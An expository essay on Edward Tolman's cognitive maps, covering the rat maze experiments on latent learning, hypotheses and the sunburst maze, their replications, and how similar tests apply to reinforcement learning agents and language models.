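# Tolman's cognitive maps and the tests for internal maps in animals and artificial agents

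## What Tolman meant by a map

A cognitive map is an internal representation of places and the relations between them, which an animal or a machine can use to choose routes it was not trained on. The term comes from Edward Tolman, an American psychologist who studied rats in mazes at Berkeley. He introduced it in a 1947 lecture, published in *Psychological Review* in 1948 as "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men". Psychologists, neuroscientists and, later, people who build artificial agents based their own tests on his experiments, to find out whether an animal or agent has an internal model of its surroundings or only a set of trained responses.

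In the usual maze experiment of Tolman's day, an experimenter put a hungry rat at the entrance once every 24 hours and let it wander until it found a box of food. Over the days the rat entered fewer blind alleys, and eventually it ran from start to food in a few seconds. Researchers agreed on these results but disagreed about what had changed inside the rat.

### The switchboard and the map room

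One side of the debate was the stimulus-response school. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) lists its leading figures as Thorndike, Guthrie, Spence and above all Clark Hull of Yale. They held that learning strengthens or weakens links between a stimulus and an action, and that the animal needs no representation of the maze's layout. In their view, the sight and smell of a junction, together with sensations from the rat's stomach and muscles, trigger a turn, and practice changes which turn they trigger.

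The school had two explanations of how the correct links become strongest. One group relied on frequency. Running a maze pairs the crucial stimuli with the correct response more often than with any wrong one, and the more frequent pairing forms the stronger link. The other group, which included Hull, relied on need reduction. A correct turn brings a hungry rat to food sooner than a blind alley does, and the drop in hunger strengthens whatever links came just before it. For example, if a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food, the link between tone and press grows stronger, and after enough repetitions the tone triggers the press even when the rat is not very hungry.

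Tolman compared this picture of the nervous system to a telephone switchboard, with calls coming in from the sense organs and messages going out to the muscles. Hull himself used the comparison in 1943, describing the brain as "a kind of automatic switchboard" (quoted in Delmore, 2025, *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*). He also advised his colleagues to think of the animal as a self-maintaining robot built of unfamiliar materials, so that they would not read human thoughts into it, and this advice is still useful for anyone scoring an animal's behavior in a maze.

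Tolman and the other "field theorists" held that the central office is "far more like a map control room". The nervous system lets in only some stimuli and turns them into "a tentative, cognitive-like map of the environment", and the routes and relationships on this map determine what the animal does. Goodman traces the idea to Tolman's 1932 book, *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men*, in which the animal learns links between stimuli, such as that one corner leads to another. These links don't specify a left or right turn, so the animal can use them for whatever goal it has.

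### Narrow maps and wide maps

Tolman wanted his experiments to support two assumptions. The first was that learning consists of building up "sets" (roughly, states of readiness) in the nervous system, and that these sets function like cognitive maps. The second was that the maps range from narrow to broad. A narrow strip-map contains a single path from the animal's position to the goal. A broad, comprehensive map covers a wider area, so it still works when the start or the route changes. Either kind may be correct or incorrect, depending on whether it leads the animal to the goal.

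Suppose a rat has learned to leave its start box, turn right at a junction and find food under a window. It may have a map of the whole room, a map of that one path, or no map, just a strong link between the junction and a right turn. While the box, the junction and the food stay where they are, the rat runs the same path in the same time in all three cases, so counting errors can't distinguish them, however many trials the experimenter adds. If the experimenter then moves the start box to the opposite side of the room, so that the window lies to the left of the junction, only a rat with a map of the whole room has the information it needs to turn left. This is why Tolman said that the two kinds of map differ in their effects only when something in the environment changes.

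Moving the start box doesn't separate the strip-map from the bare habit, though. Only the strip-map includes the food at the far end, so an experimenter has to change something about the food to tell the two apart.

Tolman sorted his evidence into five kinds of experiment. The latent learning experiments tested whether rats learn a maze in which they get no reward. The "vicarious trial and error" experiments examined rats' hesitation at choice points. The third and fourth kinds were "searching for the stimulus" and "hypotheses". In the fifth, "spatial orientation", trained rats faced new paths or new starting points, as in the well-known maze whose paths fan out like a sunburst. Tolman conceded that only this last kind bears on how wide the maps are. The middle three get less attention today, but they show how broadly he was prepared to use the word "map".

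### Hesitation at the choice point

A rat at a junction often stops and looks back and forth before it goes one way. The psychologist Karl Muenzinger named this vicarious trial and error (VTE). Tolman studied it mostly by having rats jump at one of two doors that differed in brightness or pattern. The correct door opened onto food, and the wrong one stayed shut. His rats learned to tell white from black sooner than white from gray, and they hesitated more over white and black. The hesitation began just before or just as the rats started to learn, and faded once they had mastered the problem. On problems of equal difficulty, the cleverer rats hesitated more.

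A person would hesitate more over the harder choice. Tolman argued that a person already knows the instructions, whereas a rat has to discover that brightness matters, and starts comparing the doors as it begins to catch on. His student Minium tested this on six rats. Early in each problem they hesitated more over the easy pairs, and after long practice more over the hard ones, as the explanation predicts. But another Berkeley experimenter, Jackson, found that in mazes the slower rats hesitated more. Tolman replied that rats in a maze need no instructions, since they naturally expect the same path to lead to the same place. He may be right, but if his account can explain both results, neither tests it strongly, and its best support comes from only six rats.

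The rat's hesitation is a problem for the switchboard view, because the animal seems to compare its options before it acts. But the hesitation isn't evidence that the rat knows the layout, since a rat can choose between two doors by remembering what each one led to, without knowing where anything is.

Neuroscientists have since given this hesitation more weight. Pezzulo, Cartoni and colleagues (2016), in *Active Inference, epistemic value, and vicarious trial and error*, link it to "forward sweeps" in the hippocampus, a brain structure that matters for spatial memory. During a sweep, place cells, neurons that each fire in one area of an environment, fire for positions along the maze arm that the rat is considering. The sweeps appear early in learning and soon vanish, which the researchers interpret as a shift from deliberation to habit. Bett, Allison and colleagues (2012), in *The neural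 substrates of deliberative decision making*, found that rats with hippocampal damage chose less accurately in a task where the rewarded place kept changing, and that undamaged rats hesitated more before they found the reward than afterwards. So a practised animal that doesn't hesitate may still have a map.

The measurement is also crude. *Humans account for cognitive costs when finding shortcuts*, a navigation study, counts an event whenever a participant nearly stops and turns by more than ten degrees per frame, which does not distinguish people who are deliberating from people who are merely lost.

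### Hudson's shocked rats

Bradford Hudson gave hungry rats a shock when they touched a food cup mounted on a small striped pattern. One shock was usually enough to make a rat avoid the pattern, or heap sawdust over it, days or weeks later. Hudson noticed that the rats seemed to look around after the shock for whatever had hit them, so he rigged the cage to go dark at the moment of the shock while the pattern and cup dropped out of sight. The lights came back on within about a second. A day later, many of these rats did not avoid the pattern, even though it had been in front of them right up to the shock. If learning were simply a matter of pairing the pattern with the shock, they should have learned to fear it. Tolman concluded that a rat has to look actively for the stimuli that matter, rather than passively taking in everything present.

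The later record is mixed. Suboski, Greenner and Spevack (1967), in *A failure to obtain “Hudson’s effect” following one-trial discriminated avoidance training*, used a lit wall as the warning and found that rats avoided it no more strongly when it stayed lit after the shock began. Keith-Lucas (1973), in *Avoidance learning to stimulus objects presented following shock*, went further than Hudson and found a clear effect. He shocked rats as they took a sugar pellet from a striped panel, removed the panel in the dark, and then lowered a rubber toy hedgehog into the cage. There were 20 rats in each group. Those that saw the hedgehog 1, 5 or 10 seconds after the shock avoided it the next day, but those that saw it after 40 seconds did not. Hardly any avoided the panel. Wilkie, Pinel and Mana (1986), in *Postshock learning and conditioned defensive burying*, also found that rats learned about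 the source of a shock after the shock had happened.

Rats do seem, then, to search for what harmed them, at least in some set-ups, which supports Tolman's claim about selection. But the rat learns that one object is dangerous, which involves no relation between places, so this knowledge is a map only in a very weak sense.

### Krech's hypotheses

David Krech, who then published as Krechevsky, gave rats a problem with no solution. His box had a series of choice points with lighted or dark doors on the left and right, and he randomised which door was correct over each day's 40 choices. The rats still chose in patterns. One might take nearly all the right-hand doors for a while, then nearly all the left-hand ones, then the dark ones. Krechevsky, in *Hypothesis versus chance in the pre-solution period in sensory discrimination-learning*, describes the animal as "attempting various solutions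 and giving them up when they fail". He took the suggestion from Karl Lashley, who had formed the same impression while training several hundred rats but had no objective way of recording it.

The stimulus-response school answered with a theory, described in *Gradual versus sudden solution of discrimination problems by chimpanzees* (Spence, 1938), in which every feature of a door gains strength when food follows, and the animal solves the problem once the correct feature outweighs all the others. Suppose the right-hand door has a strength of 30 and the left-hand one 20, and being lit adds 4. The rat goes right whichever door is lit, since 30 is more than 24. Food keeps adding to the strength of the light, and when that passes 10 the rat switches to the lit door. An observer sees the rat try "right", drop it and hit on "light", although the strengths changed gradually.

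Bähner, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, studied the same question with better tools. Their rats chose between two levers, with a light and a sound as cues, under one of eight possible rules such as "go to the light", "go left" or "alternate". An algorithm searched for runs of trials that fitted one simple rule better than chance and better than any other rule. The rats followed a median of seven of the eight rules, in runs of about 14 trials. Nineteen rats rewarded at random, as in Krech's insoluble problem, did much the same. Random choices produce runs too, so the researchers ran the algorithm on a simulated agent that chose at random. It found rule-like runs in significantly fewer of that agent's trials. About 36 per cent of the rats' trials fitted no rule.

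Krech's observation holds up, but his interpretation does not require a cognitive map. When the researchers fitted learning models to the rats' behavior, the models reproduced the sudden jumps in performance only if attention to one feature at a time guided the choice. Such a model stores how much reward each action brings and a filter on what to attend to, but no layout. Tolman wrote that Krech's "hypotheses" were simply cognitive maps that the rat tries one after another, but a rule such as "take the dark door" contains no places.

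### What makes a map narrow

Tolman named four conditions that seem to produce strip-maps: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too many repetitions of the original path, and overly strong motivation or frustration. He gave only this summary, saying he had no time to present the evidence.

Most of the evidence in Goodman's review comes from a cross-shaped maze. The experimenter trains a rat from one arm and then releases it from the opposite one. The rat counts as a place learner if it goes to where the food was, and as a response learner if it repeats its old turn. Most rats go to the place after a little training and repeat the turn after a lot of training. Rooms full of visible objects favour place learning, and bare rooms favour response learning. Physical restraint, the smell of a predator and drugs that cause anxiety all make rats more likely to repeat the turn. The effect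 of brain damage depends on its location, since place learning relies mainly on the hippocampus and response learning on the dorsolateral striatum.

In mazes filled with water, however, some rats prefer the turn from the outset, possibly because swimming is stressful. Repeating a turn also does not show that a rat has a strip-map, since a rat with no map would do it too. The psychologist Frank Restle concluded from the early experiments that rats are not by nature either place learners or turn learners.

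Tolman's list is also a list of ways a test can give a false negative. If a rat fails after weeks of identical runs in a bare room, the result may reflect the training more than what rats can do.

Tolman applied the list to people too, and blamed narrow maps for regression, fixation and aggression redirected at outsiders. In *Cognitive Maps in Bemazed Rats, and Humans* (Mapping as Process), a historian of cartography objects that by this point the map has become a whole world view.

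### Whether Tolman meant a map in the head

On the standard reading, broadly shared by textbooks, neuroscientists and his recent biographer, Tolman broke with behaviourism in 1948. Behaviourism explained behaviour through observable stimuli and responses, and treated anything in between as an aid to calculation. On this account, Tolman's rats did things that only real internal representations could explain, and so he opened the way to cognitive psychology.

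Delmore, a philosopher, thinks this is a serious misreading. He argues that Tolman stayed a behaviourist, and that the map was a metaphor in a quarrel among behaviourists about whether physiology would leave psychology anything of its own to explain. Tolman's side of that quarrel went back to William James, and Hull's to Alexander Bain and John Watson. Delmore points out that Tolman hardly mentioned maps in the remaining dozen years of his career, and that in 1959 he called his theoretical concepts "merely an aid to thinking". John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, whose 1978 book made the cognitive map a theory about the hippocampus, also took Tolman's maps to be metaphors and distinguished their own from them. A 1949 diagram that Tolman himself labelled a cognitive map shows, instead of a place, a person whose way to sexual activity is blocked by punishment and who turns aggression on an outgroup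 to win social approval.

The evidence from Tolman's later career is strong, but his 1948 wording is harder for Delmore to explain, because Tolman wrote that something like a field map "gets established in the rat's brain". Delmore replies that a "field map" was an explanatory diagram of a kind Tolman had used since the early 1930s. This is possible, but it fits poorly with the phrase "in the rat's brain". Delmore also holds that none of the experiments in Tolman's paper require representations, but he argues this for only one of them, the sunburst maze, where a lamp marked the goal.

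Testers today don't need to decide what Tolman intended, but his vagueness left the idea open to criticism. Sharp (2024), in *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, recalls the stimulus-response school's complaint that the idea was circular: flexible behaviour was taken as proof that the animal had a map, and the map was whatever made behaviour flexible. To avoid this circularity, a tester has to say beforehand that the map contains places and the relations between them, and work out which changes an agent with that knowledge would cope with and an agent without it would not.

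### The same question for machines

An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a rat, a robot or a program moving through a simulated maze. For a program, reward is a number it receives after acting, say 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which an agent learns from reward how to act. Bähner and colleagues describe its classic form, in which the agent learns how much reward to expect from each action in each state, or situation. This expected reward is the action's value, and the agent learns to favour the action with the highest value. This is close to Hull's view, in that a high value for "turn right" at a junction contains no information about what is round the corner.

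Many artificial agents are neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections. Training adjusts the strengths of these connections, which normally stay fixed afterward. A network's activations are the numbers its units take on, and they change with the input. Researchers look for a map in these activations much as neuroscientists look for one in the firing of cells. In machine learning, an agent's internal model of its environment is called a world model, and a cognitive map is a world model of space. An agent with a world model can simulate the consequences of its actions before it takes them, an idea that *From Focused Thought to Reveries*, a paper on robot memory, credits to Craik.

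An agent could also have such a model without using it. Its activations might encode a map while trained habits determine every turn. The tests therefore have to establish separately whether the agent has a map, how wide the map is, and whether the agent uses it to decide where to go.

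## Testing whether anything is learned without reward

A learner that only strengthens whatever led to food can learn nothing in a maze without food, but one that records which paths lead where can still build a map of it. Tolman therefore began his list of evidence with latent learning, which is learning that shows in behaviour only once the learner has a reason to use it.

### Three groups in one maze

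The experimenter gives hungry rats one run a day through a maze with no food at the end, and feeds them later in their home cages. After some days, the experimenter starts putting food in the goal box for every run. Two other groups run the same maze on the same schedule, one with food from the first day and the other with none throughout. The experimenter counts how often each rat enters a blind alley.

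On the first day with food, the rat finds it only at the end of the run, so its errors that day still belong to the unrewarded period. On the next run, if the rat learned nothing from the earlier runs, it should do about as well as the always-fed rats did on their second day. If it learned where the blind alleys are, it should do about as well as the always-fed rats are doing by then.

H. C. Blodgett ran the first such experiment at Berkeley and published it in 1929. His maze had six units, and his three groups of rats found food there starting on the first, third and seventh day. The two late groups barely improved until the food appeared, and then their errors dropped steeply. In 1930, Tolman and his colleague Honzik added a group that never found food, which Blodgett had not included. They used a longer maze of 14 T-shaped units, and their late group found food from day 11. In the plot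 of their data in Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, the late group did as well on day 12 as rats that had found food every day. Another textbook figure, Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, shows the rats that never found food improving only a little over 17 days.

How much that one day rules out depends on the habit learner one has in mind. A simple model-free learner stores only a value Q(s, a) for each action a at each junction s. After every step it applies the rule

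Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the next junction and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Ten days without food leave every value at zero. The meal on day 11 raises the value of the last turn only. On day 12 some of that value passes back to the thirteenth junction, and at this pace the correct turn at the first junction has no value until day 24. The rats needed one day.

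A habit learner can improve faster than that if it credits every turn of a run that ended in food, giving the latest turns the most credit. The last turn a rat makes at a junction before moving on is the correct one, so a single meal can improve the whole route. But such a learner should improve just as sharply after its first meal on day 1, and the always-fed rats improved gradually. A sudden improvement is therefore hard to interpret without the always-fed group, which matters at least as much as the never-fed one.

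### Was there really no reward?

The rats that were never fed in the maze still improved a little, so perhaps something else was rewarding them. The obvious candidate is the moment at the end of each run when a person lifted the rat out and returned it to its cage. A stimulus-response theorist can say that this mild reward strengthened the correct links a little every day.

A mild reward alone does not explain why the errors then dropped so suddenly, but Hull's last system, published in 1952, can explain the drop without a map. In that system, the tendency to make a response is roughly the product of habit strength, drive (such as hunger) and incentive, and only incentive depends on the size of the reward. Suppose ten days of being lifted out of the maze have given the correct turn at some junction a habit strength of 0.6 and the blind alley 0.4. With drive held at 1 and an incentive of 0.1,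 the two tendencies are 0.06 and 0.04, so close that random fluctuation will often reverse their order. Food raises the incentive to 1 and the gap to 0.2, so the rat abruptly stops making mistakes, using habits it already had.

An experiment at the University of Iowa by Spence, a leading stimulus-response theorist, and Lippitt is harder to explain in this way. Tolman thought it was probably the best demonstration of latent learning. Their Y-shaped maze had food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats, which had eaten and drunk their fill before each session, made four runs a day for seven days, two to each side. After each run, the experimenter put them in a cage with other rats. Spence and Lippitt then deprived half the rats of food and the other half of water. On the first test run, the hungry rats went left more often than right and the thirsty rats went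 right more often than left, and both differences were statistically reliable. The rats had joined other rats equally often after left and right turns, so the two habits should have been equally strong, and multiplying equal habits by any incentive leaves them equal.

Hull's school could still explain this result. It proposed that the sight of food triggers faint eating movements, that these become linked to the surroundings, and that hunger later revives them and draws the animal toward the food. This may be what happened, but a theory in which the left arm of the maze evokes something that stands for food is already close to Tolman's.

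Spence and Lippitt also published a result in 1946 that fits Tolman's theory less well. The rats were thirsty during training, with water down one arm and, for some of them, food down the other. When later tested hungry instead of thirsty, the rats still ran to the water side. Tolman included overly strong motivation among the things that make maps narrow, which covers this case because a thirsty rat would have no attention to spare for food. That is plausible, but with this clause added the theory can explain a failure as easily as a success. The animal's state during the unrewarded phase can therefore decide the result of a test.

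Thistlethwaite's 1951 critical review of the experiments on both sides filled 33 pages of *Psychological Bulletin*. The debate then faded without a clear winner, though students are taught otherwise. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) examined 48 introductory textbooks published between 1948 and 2004. The errors that persisted included the claims that the experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement, that behavioural theories could not account for them, and that the cognitive map is the only explanation left. The Macmillan caption contains the first of these errors in its statement that the rats learned the maze although "they had never received reinforcements".

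In the 1970s, Haraway and colleagues proposed another alternative, which they called stimulus adaptation. Unrewarded days let a rat get used to the maze, and a rat that has stopped sniffing at the walls may learn faster once there is food, whether or not it knows the layout. Another control group could test this by spending the unrewarded days in a maze of the same materials but a different layout. If those rats also improve overnight, familiarity explains the improvement.

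These experiments can show that an animal stores knowledge separately from reward, which rules out a simple model-free learner, but they reveal little about how much of the maze the animal knows. Blodgett's rats and Tolman and Honzik's rats always ran from the same start to the same goal box, so a strip-map of that one route, with its blind alleys marked, would have been enough. The Iowa rats needed to know only that food was on the left and water was on the right.

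### Mice left alone in a labyrinth

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did away with daily runs and with picking the animal up after each one. They connected each mouse's home cage by a short tunnel to a dark labyrinth, which branches at 63 junctions into 64 dead ends, and filmed the mouse from below for seven hours. Ten mice had gone without water for up to a day and could get it, a drop at a time, from a spout in one dead end. Ten others had food and water at home and could get nothing in the labyrinth. One of these barely went in, and the researchers left it out of the analysis.

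The other nine unrewarded mice spent 44 per cent of the night in the labyrinth, against 47 per cent for the thirsty mice, and explored it equally well. The researchers counted the visits a mouse made to dead ends, including repeats, before it had seen 32 of the 64, and divided 32 by that count. An explorer that never revisits a dead end scores 1.0, and one that turns at random scores 0.23. The thirsty mice averaged 0.385 and the unrewarded mice 0.384.

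The researchers also simulated a walker with no memory of places. It had only four turning biases copied from each mouse, such as a preference for going forward over turning back and for alternating left and right. It still reached about 87 per cent of the mice's efficiency. An agent may therefore cover new ground well just because it has good turning habits, so evidence of a map has to come from what the animal does when it has somewhere to go.

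The thirsty mice quickly learned the route to the spout, which takes six correct choices among three options each. Their errors fell by a factor of about 2.7 over the first ten or so drinks. To check that the mice weren't following their own scent, the researchers rotated the labyrinth 180 degrees for four trained mice. Three went straight to the true location of the water, and the fourth tried the mirror-image spot once before going there.

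Ten drinks is far fewer than the thousands of trials a mouse needs in standard laboratory choice tasks, so the mice may well have learned much of the layout before their first drink. But one mouse found the spout after 75 seconds, and its rate of drinking jumped fivefold only at 1,380 seconds. Its long direct runs to the water from distant parts of the labyrinth became five times as frequent only at 2,070 seconds. A mouse with a complete map at its first drink could have made those runs at once, so either this mouse's map was still incomplete or the mouse did not use it.

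The return home is more striking. Most of the mice began their first direct run to the exit from a dead end in the deepest part of the labyrinth, so they made six correct choices in a row with no practice. For an animal choosing at random among three directions, the odds of this are 1 in 729. The real odds are better, because mice tend to take turnings that lead outward and every visit has to end with a direct run of some length. The experiment also doesn't rule out reward as an explanation, since if being carried back to the cage could reward Blodgett's rats, walking home could reward these mice.

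Two later mouse studies support the idea that learning can come before reward. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* reports that mice learn the shortest way to a shelter while exploring, before anything has threatened them. This is the latent learning design with a threat in place of food. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Rosenberg, fitted computational models to the behavior of mice in a new labyrinth that the experimenters could rearrange. The models suggest that much of the learning happens before the first reward. Mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus kept this ability, and their main deficit was that they explored less efficiently and so learned later. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that the map is in the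 hippocampus. Because this study's evidence for learning before reward comes from fitted models, a late-rewarded group would test it more directly.

### Agents that explore before they know the goal

Reinforcement learning has a formal version of Blodgett's experiment. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent first explores an environment without reward over a number of separate attempts, called episodes. The experimenter then gives it a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. An adversary may choose this function to make the agent fail. The agent must work out a near-optimal way to behave using only its records from exploration. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) calls the two parts the exploration phase and the planning phase, and scores an algorithm by how many exploration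 episodes it needs.

The simple model-free learner from the 14-unit maze fails here because all its values are still zero when exploration ends. To pass, an agent has to visit every place that matters often enough to learn where each action leads. It can then work backwards from the last step for any reward function, choosing the best action at each point given the best continuation. *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2021) summarises the central result, that the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially, whatever the reward function. It also reports a proof that the number grows exponentially with the length of the task when the only assumption is that the best values are a weighted sum of known features. A successor representation also passes a basic test of this kind. It is a table, kept apart from rewards, of how often the agent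 can expect to visit each place from each other place.

To explore well, the algorithms generate a reward of their own, which is high wherever the agent is still uncertain. Someone on Hull's side of the dispute could object that this only replaces food with curiosity as the reward, and Rosenberg and colleagues suspect something similar of their mice. The objection matters less for machines, because anyone can read the code and see that the generated reward contains nothing about the later goal. The agent still has to use its records to work out how to reach a goal it has never pursued.

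### Language models trained without rewards

Large language models usually learn first from text and then, in many cases, by reinforcement learning, in which a checker rewards their correct answers. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, added a stage of unrewarded practice before the rewarded one and concluded that language models show Tolman's latent learning.

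They adapted a standard method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes a group of answers to a question, and each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. Training makes an answer with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. In the unrewarded stage the researchers fixed every advantage at 1. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the quantity to maximise is then

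min(ρ, 1 + ε) − β · KL

where ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, ε limits how much the model gains by raising it, and the KL term, with weight β, penalises drifting away from a reference model. Right and wrong answers get the same encouragement.

The researchers trained six small text models from the Llama and Qwen families on mathematics. These are the average scores across six benchmarks, in per cent:

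| Model | Untrained | Unrewarded only | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

"Untrained" here means before this extra training. The pattern holds in every row, but the two-stage models beat the models rewarded throughout by only 0.4 to 3.1 points. Two of the six benchmarks have only 30 and 40 questions but count as much as the others in the average. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, five questions on those two account for 2.5 of the 3.1 points. Each score is also the best average the model reached, from a single run.

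A bigger problem is that the models may have received different amounts of training. Xiong and colleagues list 500 steps each for unrewarded and rewarded training but don't state how many the two-stage models received in total. If they received 500 of each, they trained for twice as long as the models they were compared with. The comparison in rats is meaningful because the late-fed group gets exactly as many runs as the always-fed group. The study lacks a control model rewarded for 1,000 steps.

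The gains from unrewarded training alone look real for some models, but probably have little to do with exploration. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Llama-3.1-8B went from 23.0 to 64.4 per cent, while the three Qwen models moved by less than one point. Meta reported a score above 80 per cent for the same Llama model at its release. The low starting score therefore probably comes from how the model lays out or ends its answers, which the unrewarded stage may have fixed.

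Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that unrewarded training cannot make performance worse. The proof assumes that the model writing the answers already favours better tokens more strongly than the reference model does. If the reference model is the starting model, the two are identical at the start of training, and the theorem's formula returns the same model unchanged. The printed objective also divides each answer's contribution by its length, which the proof leaves out as a constant even though length varies. Encouraging all sampled answers equally would have no effect on average, but dividing by length gives short answers more weight per token, so the first update in effect rewards brevity. A model that rambles until it reaches the limit of 3,072 tokens could therefore score higher just by learning to stop.

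The researchers also trained two Qwen models that read screenshots and operate graphical interfaces. On a test of finding the right spot on a screen, the smaller model rose from 62.2 to 71.8 and the larger slipped from 78.4 to 77.3. Unlike an animal in a maze, the models learned from a fixed collection of screens and did not explore. Little of the learning was latent, since in the models that improved, the gains showed before any reward was given. The method may be an efficient way to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but the experiment can't be evidence of a map because it has no layout for the model to learn.

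### Objects that were never a goal

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to the rat experiments. It tested agents in simulated mazes of connected rooms containing 20 objects. In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training. The agent passed the other five many times, but they were never goals until the test, when it had to go to one of them. This resembles the Iowa experiment more than Blodgett's, because the agent earns rewards in training while passing things it has no use for yet.

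One set of agents was trained by reinforcement learning on images, and another was trained to copy optimal routes through mazes drawn in text characters. Each agent could see only the five-by-five grid of squares around it. Training also required the networks to reconstruct what they saw, which counters the objection that they might have ignored the unused objects. Both kinds of agent did far worse on the five objects than on the familiar goals, even when they had to reach the familiar goals from new starting points. Their scores on the five objects were above zero, but an agent can sometimes find an object just by searching, so these scores aren't evidence of latent learning without knowing what searching alone would achieve.

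The researchers found the same gap in simpler text tasks, where they could locate the failure more precisely. One network learned codebooks that replace each of 40 symbols with another. It could recite a codebook and could encode a message when given the codebook, but it could not encode from memory the symbols it had never had to use in a message. The network had stored the codebook in a form it could use only for the task it had learned it from.

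Lampinen and colleagues then gave the agents a memory of past episodes. In the mazes, this significantly improved performance on the five objects, though the agents still did far worse on them than on the trained goals. But the experimenters chose which episodes to supply and always included a relevant one. A rat has to find the right memory itself, so these agents passed an easier test than the rats did.

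When the researchers trained reinforcement learning agents on episodes with a single goal each, the agents failed on the five objects even when given the relevant episodes. They had never needed to use something seen earlier in an episode to reach a later goal, so they had not learned to. An agent can therefore fail this test because it has no record of the place or because it has never learned to use the record it has.

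## Testing shortcuts, detours and new starting points

Blodgett's rats could have solved their maze with only a strip-map. To test whether an animal knows more than its route, an experimenter has to close the route or move the start and watch where the animal goes. Tolman's case for wide maps rested mainly on one experiment of this kind. It became his most famous maze experiment, but later researchers have mostly failed to reproduce its result.

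### The sunburst maze

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, trained 56 female rats on an elevated maze in a dark room. A rat ran up a short path onto a round table three feet across, crossed it into a walled alley, turned left, right and right again, and ran five feet to a box of wet food. The only light came from a 5-watt desk lamp six inches behind the food, with its reflector aimed along that last stretch.

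Only the last five of the rats' 12 training trials were full runs from the start, according to the original report, which lists every trial. In the earlier trials, the experimenters first put the rats in the food box and then started them further and further back. Tolman's 1948 summary mentions four nights of three trials, which sounds like 12 complete runs. The rats had also just spent 18 days in another maze, a string of T-junctions built by Robert Tryon, who bred rats for their scores in it. Of the 56 rats, 26 came from his "bright" line and 30 from his "dull" one.

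On the fifth day the experimenters removed the food box and everything beyond the alley, blocked the alley, and fitted 18 new paths around the table, 10 degrees apart. Path 6 ended four inches from where the entrance to the food box had been. Each rat had one trial, and the path it ran to the end counted as its choice. The rats took three and a half minutes on average, going back to the blocked alley and trying several paths for a foot or so. Three rats never chose a path. Among the other 53 rats, 19 (36 per cent) chose path 6 and nine (17 per cent) chose path 1, the outermost path on the food side.

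The room was too small for the six paths on the far left to be full length, and the researchers left these out of the scoring. A rat choosing at random among the other 12 paths has a 1 in 12 chance of taking any one of them, so between four and five of the 53 rats would be expected on each. If the rats chose at random, 19 or more would take path 6 in about two of every hundred million experiments. The original report describes the remaining 34 rats as spread over the other 11 paths "in a chance fashion", but nine of them took path 1, where about three would be expected.

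Eight rats first ran down one of the short left-hand paths, and the researchers, oddly, let them choose again and counted the second choice. But four of these eight ended up on path 1, so at most four of the 19 rats on path 6 could have chosen it second, too few to remove the preference for that path.

The lamp is the better-known problem, since a rat could have reached the right spot by running toward the light. Tolman and colleagues replied that the lamp had shone straight at the rats in training but at an angle of 50 degrees on path 6. If a similar view of the lamp had drawn the rats, they should also have favored paths 5 and 7, where the angles were 40 and 60 degrees, but only five rats took either. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because the rats had looked down several paths before choosing and could have picked whichever view they liked best. The experimenters could have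 settled the matter by moving the lamp.

### Ritchie moves the start

Benbow Ritchie later tested rats from a new starting point. He trained 50 rats to cross a table to a simple T-maze, where each rat always found food at the end of the same arm. A light hung above both arms. After 20 trials he rotated the start and the table 180 degrees, blocked the old path and offered a fan of new ones. A rat that had only learned to turn left would now go to the wrong side of the room.

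Of the 42 rats that chose, 24 took the outermost path on the side where the food had been, not the path that pointed at the food. Tolman concluded that their maps were accurate enough to guide them to the correct side of the room but not to the exact place. The neuroscientists Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, point to a simpler explanation in Ritchie's unpublished thesis. One wall of the room was lit, and in a preliminary test without the lit wall the rats "showed no preference for any one path". So the experiment rules out that the rats were simply repeating a fixed turn, but they may have learned only where the food was relative to the lit wall.

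### Forty-seven experiments

Duvelle and Grieves collected 13 published studies of the sunburst maze, including the original, which together contained 47 experiments. For each experiment, they simulated random choices to estimate how often chance would produce a given share of animals on a path. They then classified the experiment by the most popular path that animals chose more often than chance would predict.

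| Path the animals preferred | Share of the 47 experiments |
|---|---|
| Next to the trained path | 32% |
| None above chance | 26% |
| The shortcut | 17% |
| Some other, unremarkable path | 13% |
| The outermost paths | 6% |
| One indicated by a light or similar cue | 6% |

Eight experiments (17 per cent), including the original, found a preference for the shortcut. Chance alone should produce about one such result, so some animals do take the shortcut. But the later positive results are weak. One comes from four blind rats, and another from a maze in which the shortcut was also next to the trained path. Others come from people, who seem mostly to have followed a light. None of the six studies published in the 20 years after the original found a preference for the shortcut.

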